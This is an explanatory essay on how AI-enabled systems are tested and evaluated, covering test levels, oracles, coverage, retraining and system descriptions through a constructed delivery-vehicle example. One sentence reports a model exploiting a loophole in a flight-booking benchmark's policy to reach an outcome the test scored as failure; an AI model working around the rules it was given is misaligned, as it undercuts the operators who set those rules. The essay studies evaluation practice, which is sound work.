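# System-level understanding in the testing and evaluation of AI-enabled systems

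## What an AI-enabled system is and how systems are tested

An AI-enabled system is a complete working system, including its hardware, ordinary software and users, that relies on at least one learned component. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Examples of AI-enabled systems include a car that finds lane markings with a neural network, a hospital service that sorts X-rays for radiologists, and a software assistant that reads a customer's email and issues a refund. Most of the parts in such systems are conventional, such as the X-ray service's database, login page and queue.

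Training matters to testers because it leaves them without the full specification they would normally test against. *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts* (Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) explains that a learning algorithm derives a learned component's function from a sample of data. Nobody specifies that function in full and then codes it. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for government test teams, makes the same distinction, setting aside AI that consists of hand-written rules, such as expert systems and conventional grammar checkers, as "just software". Ordinary software also fails where its parts interact, but testers have long had methods for testing those interactions.

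*Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) defines a learned component as the trained model, the data pipeline that turns incoming data into model inputs, and any code that reformats the outputs. This definition seems right, because changing the routine that shrinks camera images before they reach a neural network changes how the component behaves, even though the network stays the same.

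### A delivery vehicle

The following example is constructed: no company builds this vehicle, and its numbers come from no trial. It recurs throughout.

A small delivery vehicle drives itself along city streets. Its camera takes several pictures a second. A detector, a neural network trained on labelled street photographs, puts a box around each pedestrian in each picture. A tracker links the boxes from one picture to the next to estimate where each person is and how fast they are moving. A planner uses these estimates to compute a path and a speed, and it sends a command to the brakes if the vehicle's path would meet a pedestrian. A human operator in a control room watches the video and can stop the vehicle. Only the detector is a learned component; the tracker and the planner are ordinary code.

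### Model, agent and deployed system

People use "the AI" to mean a model, an agent or a deployed system. A model is an architecture together with the parameters that training produced. An agent is a model together with tools it can call, a memory, and a control loop that feeds the result of each step into the next. A deployed system consists of the models or agents in service, the equipment around them, the people who operate them and the organisation in which those people work. The delivery vehicle contains a model, which is the detector's network, and the vehicle and its operator together are a deployed system. The vehicle has no agent in this sense, because the network only marks the boxes and fixed code does everything else.

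Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, use these three nested levels and argue that each larger level adds behaviour that tests of the smaller one cannot show. An agent with a memory may behave differently a week later even though nobody has declared a change to it. Deploying agents also changes which staff make which decisions, and this changes how the whole system performs even though the technology stays the same.

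The same fault can take different forms depending on where it occurs. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, gives the example of a model that produces false information. In a general-purpose model, this may be a made-up historical fact. In a customer-service chatbot, it may be a made-up refund policy, and a system that can take actions may then process the wrong refund.

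Engineers call the software around an agent's model a harness or scaffold. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that anyone who evaluates an agent evaluates the harness and model together. An agent's score therefore reflects both. The article also distinguishes an agent's trajectory, the whole sequence of steps, tool calls and state changes on a task, from the outcome. For example, a booking agent may end its trajectory with a message that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

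Regulators need a boundary between model and system as much as testers do, but they have not agreed on one. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model", with much of the vagueness concerning where a model ends and a system begins. For neural networks, they propose that a model consists of trained parameters and architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. By that definition, a model with a chat window is a system, though a much smaller one than a vehicle with brakes and an operator. Courts have also had to distinguish models from systems. In the Chinese AlienChat case, which Sun and colleagues describe, the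 court held the developers of an application, rather than the underlying model, responsible for obscene output because parts of the application outside the model had elicited it.

### Testing, evaluation and the decision to deploy

Testing produces data about a system's behaviour under stated conditions. Evaluators judge that data against stated criteria. Whoever decides whether to deploy the system weighs their judgement together with need, cost and schedule. According to Richard and colleagues, this decision typically rests with an authority outside the test organisation.

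In testing, a crew at a test track might send the delivery vehicle towards a dummy pedestrian 40 times and record 38 stops. A safety engineer then evaluates the result by comparing it with a criterion the company wrote beforehand and closely examining the other two runs. Finally, a fleet manager or a city licensing office decides whether to allow the vehicle onto the streets, and may also consider other factors, such as a contract that starts in the spring. An assurance case sets out the evaluator's claim about the vehicle, the evidence for it and the argument connecting the two.

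People can look at the same record of a system's actions and disagree about whether it passed a test, because they apply different criteria. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, in a benchmark task about booking a flight, found a loophole in the policy that led to a better solution for the user. The test as written recorded a failure, and an airline might well agree with that result.

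The terminology is still unsettled. In its *Outline* (2025) for a standard on AI testing, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats testing as one of several methods of evaluation; interviewing users is another. The outline also distinguishes verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks it against the needs of a particular use. A braking module could pass verification and fail validation if its specification assumed dry roads. NIST released *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) as a draft and requested comment on the definitions of these terms.

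The division of labour also means that developers and end users know different things about a system. NIST observes that a model's developer knows the model deeply but is unlikely to know how resellers and end users will use it, while the end user knows the requirements and the context but lacks the developer's technical insight. An evaluator who talks to only one of them starts with an incomplete description of the system.

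### Component, integration, system and operational tests

Engineers usually start by testing a system's parts and work up to the whole, but the number of stages varies. *Test Levels and Test Types*, a syllabus text from ASTQB, the American board that certifies software testers, lists five stages. The Department of Defense guidebook calls for results at the component, subsystem, full-system and mission levels. Four stages are enough to follow the argument about AI-enabled systems.

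A component test checks whether one part, taken by itself, does its own job. For the detector, testers run the network on pictures that the developers kept out of training and compare its boxes with boxes that people drew. Jöckel and colleagues give an accuracy of at least 95% as a typical objective. Because any such score comes from a sample, testers can also demand a stated confidence, for instance 99.9%, that the true accuracy is no lower. The training data need separate checks, so ISTQB's *Certified Tester* syllabus for AI testing treats input data testing and model testing as separate subjects.

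An integration test combines parts and checks how they interact. For example, the detector might report where a pedestrian stood a fifth of a second ago, and the tracker might treat this as the current position. Each part would pass its own test, but together they would misplace anyone who is moving. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends that testers first complete stand-alone tests of the AI component and then integrate it in small steps, testing at each step, because unexpected behaviour can appear when parts are combined. If something goes wrong during integration, the stand-alone results let engineers make informed adjustments to the component.

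A system test checks whether the complete system fulfils its purpose, such as whether a vehicle stops for pedestrians. Some properties exist only at this level. Lewis and colleagues collected 163 quality attributes from standards and earlier studies, merged them into 80 groups and sorted these by where a tester could assess them. They judged 44 groups testable on the component and 10 testable only on the whole system. A group could fall into more than one category, and 65 of the 80 described properties of the system that also place requirements on the component. One example is co-existence, the ability of a product to share computing resources with others without harming them. The detector's developers cannot test this alone, but it limits how much processor time the detector may take from the planner.

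An operational test checks whether the system still serves its purpose when ordinary users operate it under realistic conditions. For the delivery vehicle, that means rain, a dirty lens, and an operator near the end of a shift. The Department of Defense guidebook says testers should assess operator training on representative personnel, "not engineers, contractors, or 'golden' crews". The US military has separate rules and a separate office for this stage. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) comes from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whereas the guidebook comes from the research and engineering side.

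Much more work has gone into the component stage than into the later ones. Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, found significant research on testing the model alone but limited work on integration and on systems in service. When Lewis and colleagues asked 22 practitioners which properties they test or ought to test, accuracy made up about 19% of the 128 answers, and the next most frequent properties about 6% each. The survey was small and its question combined what practitioners test with what they think they should test, so it is only a rough guide to practice.

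The balance of research on testing agents has shifted since 2023. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) maps 262 papers on validating systems that act over many steps, 209 of them from 2025 and 2026. The largest group, 105 papers, is about evaluating behaviour, while only 14 deal mainly with whether acceptable behaviour lasts over time. These counts measure how much attention each topic gets, not the quality of the work. Mirto and colleagues conclude that component and integration tests are still necessary but cover only part of what an evaluator has to show.

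### Oracles, coverage and loops

A test oracle is a way of telling whether an output is correct. For the detector, the boxes that people drew are the oracle. For the planner, there is no single correct speed to compare with the output. For the whole vehicle, checking only whether it stopped is not enough, because a vehicle that brakes at every shadow would pass. Chandrasekaran and colleagues list the lack of a reliable oracle among the overarching difficulties in testing machine learning.

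Coverage is the extent to which a set of tests exercises what could matter, according to a stated measure. What could matter depends on the operating conditions, meaning the places, inputs, users and circumstances in which the system is meant to work. Testers could list the relevant factors, such as rain or a dirty lens, and check their combinations. Jöckel and colleagues write that, in practice, teams often skip the list and stop when they have used every case in the test set, so the tests may include very few snow-covered traffic signs, for example. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) adds a second requirement for AI, that the test cases be statistically representative of the target environment. A test set could include every kind of weather and still give a misleading average if half its pictures showed fog but fog was rare in the target environment.

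In an open-loop test, the system runs on recorded inputs, and its outputs do not affect later inputs. If the planner commands the brakes during a replay of street video, the video still shows the vehicle moving at its recorded speed. In a closed-loop test, on a track or in a simulator, the outputs change later inputs as they do in use. When the planner commands the brakes, the vehicle slows, and the next image shows the pedestrian from a different distance.

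Repeating a test on an unchanged system can also give different outcomes. This is called run-to-run variation. How far a tester can explain these differences depends on their access to the system. With black-box access, a tester can only give inputs and see outputs, while inside access also lets them examine design documents, code, model internals, training data or logs.

### What a score of 95% leaves open

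Suppose the detector has 95% recall on its own test, meaning that it finds 95 of every 100 pedestrians whom people marked in the test pictures. Recall differs from accuracy, which is the share of all outputs that are right. If only one in twenty pictures contained a person, a detector that never reported anybody would still be 95% accurate. What can an evaluator infer from the detector's 95% recall about whether the vehicle stops for pedestrians, and what else must the evaluator know?

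The score is the same whether the five misses are distant figures whom the detector finds a moment later or people in dark clothes at dusk whom it misses in picture after picture. In the first case, the vehicle may still stop in time every time. To tell the cases apart and work out what follows, the evaluator needs to know how the test pictures compare with the streets, what the tracker does when a box disappears, how much distance the vehicle needs to stop, and whether the operator has time to react. These facts appear in different descriptions of the vehicle. A data-flow diagram would show where the tracker fits but might omit the operator, while a chart of who can stop an action would show the operator but might omit the tracker. A description suited to one kind of question, like either of these, is called a perspective.

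*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* describes a test process that needs only black-box access, can run independently of development, and relies mainly on knowledge of the environment. For the delivery vehicle, testers would sample street situations in the right proportions and count the stops, without examining how the vehicle works inside. The case for structural knowledge depends on whether testers can run enough trials to catch rare failures this way, and on how much of the result still holds after somebody changes a part.

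## How testing changes when part of the system is learned

Counting stops on sampled streets gives good evidence about common situations but poor evidence about rare ones. Suppose a city wants to know that the delivery vehicle strikes a pedestrian less than once in 100 million hours of driving. If such accidents happen at a constant rate, testers would need about 300 million hours without one to be 95% confident, which is about 34,000 years of continuous driving for a single vehicle. *Testing System Intelligence* (Sifakis, 2023) gives the same rate, 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, as an example of what random testing cannot guarantee in practice.

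Testers of conventional systems also cannot test every case, so they infer from a few tests how the system will behave in many untested ones. According to Sifakis, a tester with black-box access can try every input only on very simple systems, such as logic circuits without memory. For all other systems, testers have to choose which tests to run. Richard and colleagues describe this selection as intrinsic to testing, and say the skill lies in finding the smallest set of tests that uncovers the most behaviour of interest.

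Four conditions let testers generalise from a small set of tests: a written specification, system behaviour that engineers can reason about from the parts, grounds for treating untested inputs like tested ones, and a version that stays fixed. Richard and colleagues use eight assumptions, but the additional ones matter mainly for agents. Even the delivery vehicle, which has only one learned component, makes all four conditions harder to satisfy.

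### A written specification

A specification defines the correct output even for inputs that nobody has tried yet. Suppose the planner's specification requires it to command the brakes whenever a pedestrian's predicted position comes within two metres of the vehicle's path during the next four seconds. A tester can invent a street scene, use the rule to work out whether the brakes should engage, and compare that with what the planner does.

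The detector's developers have no such rule for finding pedestrians, and their definition of the task is also incomplete. Somebody has to decide whether to count a child in a pushchair, a cyclist wheeling a bicycle, or a reflection in a shop window as a pedestrian. The people who label the pictures decide this one picture at a time, and their decisions do not cover unlabelled pictures. Breck, Cai and colleagues, who drew up 28 tests and monitoring needs from experience with machine learning at Google, argue that specific tests are difficult to write because developers can hardly specify a model's predictions in advance.

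Developers usually use a statistical requirement in place of the missing rule. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) defines such a specification as an evaluation dataset, a set of quality measures and a threshold for each measure. A system is acceptable if it meets every threshold. For the detector, the dataset might be 10,000 street pictures, with thresholds of at least 95% recall and at most a twentieth of a second per picture. To limit the risk of passing a bad system by chance, Alenezi calls an acceptance procedure sound at level δ if the probability of accepting an unacceptable system is at most δ.

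This is a specification that a team can enforce automatically, but it constrains an average, while the planner's specification constrains each case. A detector may therefore comply with its specification even when it misses a pedestrian, whereas a single failure to brake for a pedestrian violates the planner's.

### Behaviour that follows from the parts

If the vehicle brakes late because of a fault in the planner, an engineer can step through the code to find the faulty line, but the detector has no equivalent line to find. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), an early survey of the field, notes that bugs in conventional software lie in the code, whereas bugs in machine learning may lie in the data, the learning program or the underlying software framework. When the detector misses people in dark coats at dusk, the program that runs the network may be working as intended, and the cause may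 be a shortage of dusk photographs in the training data.

Sifakis points out that anyone can compute a neural network's output layer by layer if its values flow in one direction. However, he thinks turning that arithmetic into a model of behaviour that a person can reason with is out of reach for now, because the networks have nonlinear functions and a complex structure. He concludes that only black-box testing applies to neural networks. This is slightly too strong, since the Department of Defense guidebook notes that formal methods, which are mathematical proof techniques, can in some cases bound a trained model's worst-case error.

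Reasoning about a system from its parts also requires knowing how the parts affect one another. If a distance sensor has a guaranteed error of less than ten centimetres, the tracker's programmer can design for ten centimetres and ignore how the sensor works. The programmer cannot tell from the detector's 95% recall whether its misses occur singly or in long runs. Alenezi, citing a case study of software teams at Microsoft, describes learned components as entangled with one another in ways that defeat modular design. The vehicle's components can become dependent in a similar way. Suppose the detector tends to draw its boxes a little too low, and the tracker's programmer corrects for this. A retrained detector that draws accurate boxes would score better on its own test but make the tracker's position estimates worse.

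### Grounds for treating untested inputs like tested ones

Suppose the vehicle's brakes stop it in 3 metres from 20 km/h and in 5 metres from 25 km/h on the same dry road. Testers can roughly estimate the stopping distance from 22 km/h without testing it. Design of experiments, the standard set of statistical methods for planning physical tests, depends on this kind of interpolation. According to the guidebook, these methods assume that the response is continuous between test points and that the variation at the tested points limits the interpolation error. Physical systems have exceptions, but engineers mostly know where they are and can place extra tests there. For example, an aircraft's performance can change abruptly near Mach 1, and a two-way voice conversation deteriorates sharply as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds.

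Ordinary software is not necessarily smooth either, since a small change in input can sharply change its behaviour. The planner may switch from gentle slowing to full braking when a pedestrian is one centimetre closer, and a calendar routine may work on every day except 29 February. The guidebook compares learned models with physics-based and standard statistical models, so its argument about smoothness does not by itself distinguish learned models from conventional code.

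Testers of conventional software can read the source code to find the conditions at which processing branches. Inputs that follow the same branch go through the same operations, so testers can sort inputs into equivalence classes, groups that they expect the program to handle alike. They run one representative of each class and add tests at the boundaries, where programmers often make mistakes. The grouping may be wrong, for instance if one input in a class causes a division by zero, but a tester can check it by reading the code.

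Reading the code can also restore something like interpolation. Suppose the planner calculates stopping distance from speed, and an analyst establishes from the code that the calculated distance never falls as speed rises. If tests return 3 metres at 20 km/h and 5 metres at 25 km/h, the planner must calculate a distance between 3 and 5 metres for any speed in between. Testers can then draw inferences about 22 km/h for both the brakes and the planner, relying on physics for the brakes and on the analysis of the code for the planner.

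Neither inference holds for the detector. The program that runs a typical image network puts every picture through much the same sequence of multiplications and additions, so a single picture may execute nearly every line of code. Differences in how the network handles pictures come from its parameters, which may number hundreds of millions in vision models, and none of them corresponds specifically to dark coats at dusk. Testers can still group pictures by properties such as weather, distance or clothing, but they cannot be sure that the network treats the members of a group alike.

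Adversarial examples show this failure clearly. Someone alters a picture too slightly for a person to notice, and the network's answer changes. Sifakis uses these examples to show what goes wrong in test selection. He counts two test cases as equivalent if the property under test holds for both or fails for both, so a tester needs to run only one. The original and altered pictures look equivalent to whoever judges the output but produce different results, so the outcome of a set of tests can depend on which picture the tester happened to choose.

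Most neural networks are continuous functions, so the detector's score for "pedestrian" does not strictly jump, but it can fall so steeply between two similar pictures that continuity gives no useful limit on the error. The guidebook describes the result as a performance envelope with holes in it, meaning that unacceptable behaviour can occur intermittently throughout the operating range, not only near its edges. In most cases, no theory predicts where a learned model's behaviour will change abruptly, as an aircraft's does near Mach 1.

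Test teams that rely on design of experiments alone will therefore tend to overestimate how predictable the system is. The guidebook recommends that testers measure average and worst-case performance separately and search deliberately for failures between the planned test points. It also warns that they may be unable to repeat a test exactly. On a track, they can send the vehicle towards the same dummy at the same speed, but the sun will have moved, so the camera will record a slightly different picture.

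### A version that stays fixed

A test result applies to the version that was tested. The US National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force, describes the service's traditional testing procedure. An aircraft or weapon had to meet its technical specifications in developmental tests before operational tests began, and a failure in the operational tests sent it back to the developmental stage. This procedure works best when the design does not change before the tests are finished.

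Once the company installs the detector, its trained parameters also stay the same until somebody replaces them. But the streets change, for example when electric scooters become popular or people put on long coats in winter. Alenezi represents this by letting the distribution of incoming data change over time, so a system that met its thresholds in June may no longer meet them in December, even though its code, data and model haven't changed. Richard and colleagues likewise regard test evidence about deployed machine learning as fragile, even when no agents are involved, because populations and environments change and a system's outputs can feed back into its later data.

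Developers respond by retraining, which makes it harder for testers to decide what to retest. When a programmer changes one line of the planner, colleagues can trace which functions depend on it and focus their retesting there. Retraining the detector on snowy streets, however, may alter every parameter, and testers cannot infer from those changes that it still behaves as before at dusk. The National Academies committee therefore wants testers to evaluate a retrained model under both the previous conditions and the newly observed ones.

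The guidebook goes further and calls fixed test configurations "a thing of the past", on the grounds that plans for using machine-learning systems include continuous retraining. Many developers follow that policy, but the delivery company doesn't have to. In *Tailorable Risk-Informed AI Test and Evaluation Strategy (TRAITES) Framework*, a presentation from Virginia Tech, Lanus, Meno and Freeman (2025) base the test schedule on how the system changes. In their framework, a system that never changes gets a single test at the end of development, and one that developers update periodically gets tests at fixed intervals. A system that learns during use needs nearly continuous testing, set off by defined triggers because nobody can test every input. Testers will miss faults if updates come more often than tests.

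### Is testing AI a new problem?

The Department of Defense's guidebook sets aside rule-based AI because testers can apply standard software methods to it and meet no unique difficulty in moving from component to system. It attributes the new difficulties "almost entirely" to machine learning. These difficulties are unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in input, opaque models, very large numbers of parameters and a complex dependence on training data.

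By this classification, a pedestrian detector made of hand-written rules about shapes and colours would be "just software", even if it performed worse than the neural network. This seems the right place to draw the line, since a tester could trace a wrong box to the rule that produced it. Rule-based AI can still be hard to test, because builders of expert systems often took their rules from human specialists, and such rules can contradict one another.

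The Virginia Tech presentation divides the work more finely. Under what stays the same, Lanus and colleagues put six practices:

- matching the number and realism of tests to the level of testing
- testing both the separate parts and their integration
- deriving measures from the system's requirements
- involving experts in the field of use when planning tests
- testing safety and security
- using design of experiments to budget the tests

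They list five things as unique to AI:

- developers specify requirements through data
- training creates the system's functions from data
- interfaces between the AI and other components open new routes for attack
- the system may resist decomposition because of emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that appears only when parts work together
- the system's state may vary as it learns in use

The two documents differ in emphasis. Lanus and colleagues carry design of experiments over from conventional testing, while the guidebook expresses doubts about it. The two positions are compatible if testers use the method to spread a limited number of trials over weather, speed and lighting, and do not assume that the detector behaves well in conditions between those they tested.

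The first of three points of view that Lanus and colleagues list is that engineers already know how to test complex systems. Someone who holds this view can accept everything said so far about the detector and still deny that testers face a new problem. Few commercial programs have ever had a complete specification. Programmers work from vague documents, ask each other what was meant and test heavily to compensate.

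The problem of missing oracles is also old. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) traces it to Weyuker's 1982 work on "non-testable" programs, whose correct outputs nobody can readily determine. A simulation of next month's weather is an example. Weyuker proposed running several programs written to the same specification and comparing their outputs, and testers of machine learning have since borrowed the idea.

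Complex conventional systems also show emergent behaviour and vary from run to run. Mirto and colleagues argue that agents need new forms of validation but concede that several of the limits they describe "are not new". Researchers have long dealt with programs whose results depend on the order in which several computers finish their work. Engineers of physical control systems routinely test for late commands and outdated sensor readings. Careful testers run integration tests because they have never regarded correct parts as proof of a correct whole. On changing versions, the National Academies committee found that the Air Force's traditional process fails for AI "and software" alike.

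The sceptic can also point to medicine, where regulators approve vaccines on the strength of trials even though nobody has a detailed model of how each person's body will respond. Sifakis includes vaccines when comparing what testing can establish about different systems. If a sample of people can support a judgement about a population without such a model, a sample of street pictures might support a judgement about a detector. Engineers also have long experience of building safe systems from unreliable parts by adding backups and monitors, and the sceptic can argue that a neural network is one more such part.

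Most of these points hold, and they show that testing was not comprehensive before machine learning arrived. A National Academies report on dependable software also argues that the testing many certification schemes accept cannot generally establish a high level of dependability. According to the report, developers have to connect their tests explicitly to the properties they claim, and will probably have to fill the remaining gap with analysis.

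The sceptic's case weakens at that last step. Testing leaves a gap for both the planner and the detector. For the planner, engineers can fill it with established methods of analysis, which include reading the code, finding its branches and proving properties such as the relation between speed and stopping distance. They have little comparable for the detector.

### Differences of kind and of degree

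Sifakis compares the testing of learned systems with that of flight controllers and vaccines. For a flight controller, engineers have a mathematical model to guide the choice of tests, and he rates the resulting evidence as conclusive. For a vaccine, there is no such model, but statisticians know how to draw a sample that represents the population. For an image classifier, people can usually judge whether an answer is right, but he finds no established method for choosing the images. Self-driving systems tested in simulation have the same problem. A computer can check whether a vehicle broke a traffic rule, but testers lack a sampling method that adequately covers real driving situations.

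This suggests that missing oracles, which feature prominently in accounts of AI testing, distinguish AI-enabled systems from conventional ones only in degree. The detector's output is arguably easier to check than a weather simulation's, because almost anyone can look at a street picture and point to the pedestrians. Incomplete specifications, emergent behaviour and changing surroundings also affect conventional systems, but a learned component makes them more frequent or more severe. Whether the version stays fixed is largely the developer's choice.

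Testers lack grounds for treating untested inputs to a learned component like tested ones, and at least with present methods, this is a difference in kind from testing conventional code. Testers can read conventional code to see which inputs it handles alike, but a large trained network contains nothing comparable that they can read. This also makes retraining harder to check than an edit to the planner, because testers cannot tell which behaviour stays the same when the parameters change. The difference would become one of degree if researchers could extract reliable, readable rules from large networks or extend mathematical bounds to realistic street scenes.

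A second difference in kind is where behaviour comes from. When the planner does something odd that its specification never mentioned, the cause is code that somebody wrote, and a tester can ask why. But nobody decided that the detector should ignore dark coats at dusk. The explanation, if anyone finds one, is likely to involve the training pictures, so testers have to examine those too. This is why both data items on the Virginia Tech list survive the sceptic's objections. The item on emergent behaviour does not, because the planner can also behave in ways nobody specified, and any added component can open new routes for attack.

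Neither difference applies to the whole vehicle. Testers can still analyze the tracker, the planner and the brake controller, and these parts determine which of the detector's errors matter. Suppose the tracker's code keeps a pedestrian's estimated position for three pictures without a box and deletes it at the fourth. A single miss is then fairly harmless, but four in a row can remove the pedestrian from the planner's calculations. A tester who has read the tracker's code knows to search for runs of four misses, while someone who tests only the detector has no reason to choose that length.

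## Describing the system from several perspectives

The tracker's code doesn't specify which streets the vehicle serves, who labelled the detector's training images, or what happens when the operator presses stop. Five descriptions cover most of this information: purpose and operating conditions, functions and data flow, deployed configuration, control and feedback, and the origin of the learned parts. For a system as small as the delivery vehicle, each fits on a page or two. Each also suggests a test that a team would be unlikely to think of from the other four.

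### Purpose and operating conditions

This description covers what the vehicle is for, and where, when and among whom it has to work. The testers write it with the company and the city, because none of them knows all of it. They can follow the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a method of finding hazards, by identifying the people with a stake in the system, asking what each of them values, and restating each value as a loss. A pedestrian could lose her life, a driver behind the vehicle could be hurt when it brakes for a shadow, and the company could lose its contract. The description also lists the operating conditions and their limits. The vehicle drives at up to 25 km/h on residential streets, between seven in the morning and ten at night, in rain but not in snow, and its routes pass two schools.

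A system's purpose determines which errors matter most. *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy* (Turri, Dzombak and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a detector that finds vehicles from the air. On a short reconnaissance mission, false alarms are the bigger problem because they can overwhelm a user who has to decide quickly. In long-term surveillance, there is less time pressure and missed vehicles matter more. A detector with the same scores on both missions may therefore suit only one of them.

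The list of the delivery vehicle's routes and hours leads testers to test the vehicle outside a school at closing time, with a dozen child-sized dummies standing close together. A team that used only single adult dummies would not find out that the tracker confuses people whose bounding boxes overlap.

### Functions and data flow

Testers can start at the brakes and work backwards to find out what each part does and what passes between the parts. The brake controller receives a braking force from the planner. The planner receives each pedestrian's position and speed from the tracker. The tracker receives bounding boxes from the detector five times a second and the vehicle's speed from wheel sensors. Testers draw the parts as boxes and the connections between them as arrows, and label each arrow with its content, units, rate and delay.

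An arrow that leaves a learned component needs a more detailed label. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) propose four entries in *RAD-AI*, their extension of ordinary software documentation to AI: the type of output, a stated confidence level, how often developers update the model, and the system's fallback. For the detector, these might be boxes, 95% recall, a new version every three months, and a tracker that keeps a pedestrian in memory for three pictures.

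Testers can turn the fallback entry into a test by deleting four consecutive boxes from a recording of somebody stepping off the kerb and checking whether the planner stops braking. At five frames a second, the gap lasts 0.8 seconds. A vehicle at 20 km/h travels about 4.4 metres in that time, more than the 3 metres it needs to stop. Without the data-flow description, the team would probably test the detector and the planner separately, and neither test would include a pedestrian who disappears from the detections for 0.8 seconds.

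### Deployed configuration

Testers should inspect the vehicle itself to establish which hardware, software versions, network links and permissions it has now that it is in service, since a purchase order only records what the company meant to install. They read out the version of every program and compute the model file's checksum, a short code that changes if the file changes. They also list which programs share a processor, which networks the vehicle connects to, and which accounts can change its software.

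The inventory for this vehicle lists the detector on the same processor as the program that compresses video for the operator. When the mobile signal weakens, that program compresses harder and takes processor time from the detector. The data-flow diagram has the two programs in separate boxes with no arrow between them, so nobody would look for a connection there. With the inventory, testers know to throttle the video link and measure how long the detector takes per picture. Otherwise they would miss that the detector slows from five pictures a second to two in the same places where the operator's video is worst.

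### Control and feedback

This description shows who or what can make the vehicle move or stop, and how each of them knows when to do so. The convention in the *STPA Handbook* is to put whatever has authority above whatever it controls, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. A table can hold the same information:

| Controller | Controls | Commands | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
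| Fleet manager | Operator, vehicle | Assign a route, withdraw the vehicle | Daily incident reports |
| Operator | Brake controller | Stop, release | Video, speed |
| Planner | Motor, steering, brake controller | Path, speed, brake | Pedestrian positions, wheel speed |
| Brake controller | Brakes | Apply or release pressure | Wheel speed, brake pressure |

Both the operator and the planner can command the brake controller, and the table doesn't show whose command takes priority. Testers can check by having an operator stop the vehicle for a child the detector has missed, and then waiting. If the planner finds no pedestrian and moves off again two seconds later, the operator's stop lasts only until the planner's next decision. The data-flow diagram also has two arrows into the brake controller, but it doesn't show which has authority, so a tester could easily read them as ordinary inputs.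 The handbook lists this pattern, conflicting commands with no way to detect or resolve them, among the flaws that can become obvious as soon as somebody draws the diagram.

### Origin of the learned parts

Testers trace the detector backwards from the installed model file to its training run, the pictures used, and the instructions given to the people who labelled them. They then work forwards to establish who decides to retrain, what a new version has to pass, and how the company restores the old one. Larsen and Moghaddam propose a registry with an entry for each model, including its version, a checksum of its training data, its acceptance threshold, its owner and the date it was last retrained.

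The people who labelled the vehicle's training pictures had instructions to skip any pedestrian who was less than half visible. The same instructions applied to the test pictures, so when the detector misses such a pedestrian behind a parked van, the miss does not count against its 95% recall. Testers can measure the effect by having people relabel the test pictures with these pedestrians included and recomputing the score. A tester might try a parked van on the track without seeing the labelling instructions, but would learn only from them that the published figure excludes these pedestrians. Turri and colleagues make the general point that testers without details of the training data have difficulty knowing which unusual cases to evaluate.

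Ordinary software documentation often has no place for information specific to AI, such as what triggers retraining and where data comes from. Larsen and Moghaddam used two standard documentation templates, arc42 and C4, to describe the machine-learning platforms of Uber and Netflix. Of ten AI-specific concerns, the templates covered none fully and two partly on each platform. With the *RAD-AI* extensions, they covered eight fully and two partly. Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge that the same gap analysis shaped both the extensions and the criteria for judging them, so some of the improvement was bound to appear. The finding that the standard templates fall short is more convincing, because anyone can check whether they have a section on retraining.

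### Other divisions

Dividing the vehicle into five descriptions is a choice, and other sources divide systems differently. *A Formal Model for Artificial Intelligence Applications in Automation Systems* (2024) uses three viewpoints: components and functions, algorithms, and data. *A Compositional Approach to Creating Architecture Frameworks* (2022) groups views by concern and orders each group by level of detail. Its "logical behaviour" group runs from functional components, through logical components, to the allocation of computing resources. The vehicle's data-flow diagram and the list of programs that share a processor would both belong to this group, with the list as the more detailed view.

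Covering every important question matters more than the number of descriptions. A hospital service that sorts X-rays, for example, might need a separate description of who may see which patient's data. A reasonable rule is to add a description when it leads to a test that the existing ones do not, and to merge two when they keep leading to the same tests.

### From structure to behaviour and back

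*Digital Engineering Enhanced T&E of Learning-Based Systems* (Freeman and Wach, 2023) divides a tester's knowledge into four layers, like those of an onion. The outermost layer is the mission, which for a delivery vehicle might be to deliver parcels without hurting anyone. Next is the functional architecture, which for this vehicle means the detector, tracker and planner and their connections. The third layer is the agent's cognitive functions, meaning what the AI algorithm itself does. The innermost layer is the physical implementation, including the actual camera, processor and brakes.

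The onion orders knowledge by depth, while the five descriptions divide it by the question being answered. The onion has no separate layer for the authority to stop the vehicle or for the origin of the training data, although Freeman and Wach discuss access to that data separately.

Their argument relies on a branch of systems theory in which a morphism is a mathematical statement that two system descriptions are equivalent at a given level. At the outer level, a description covers only inputs and outputs. At the inner level, it covers the components and how they connect. If S₁ and S₂ are two structures, and B(S) is the input-output behaviour that structure S produces, then:

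- S₁ equivalent to S₂ implies B(S₁) = B(S₂)
- B(S₁) = B(S₂) does not imply that S₁ is equivalent to S₂

A program can double a number by multiplying it by two or by adding it to itself, and nobody could tell from the answers which method it uses. Although a given structure produces one behaviour, many structures, perhaps infinitely many, can produce that same behaviour.

Two delivery vehicles, one using a camera to detect pedestrians and the other using radar, both stop in all 40 runs on a dry track at noon. Low evening sun can blind the camera but does not affect the radar. The radar can miss a pedestrian beside a parked steel van because the van's echo drowns out her weaker one, while she remains clearly visible to the camera. The next test worth running depends on which sensor the vehicle relies on, and evaluators cannot learn that from the 40 runs.

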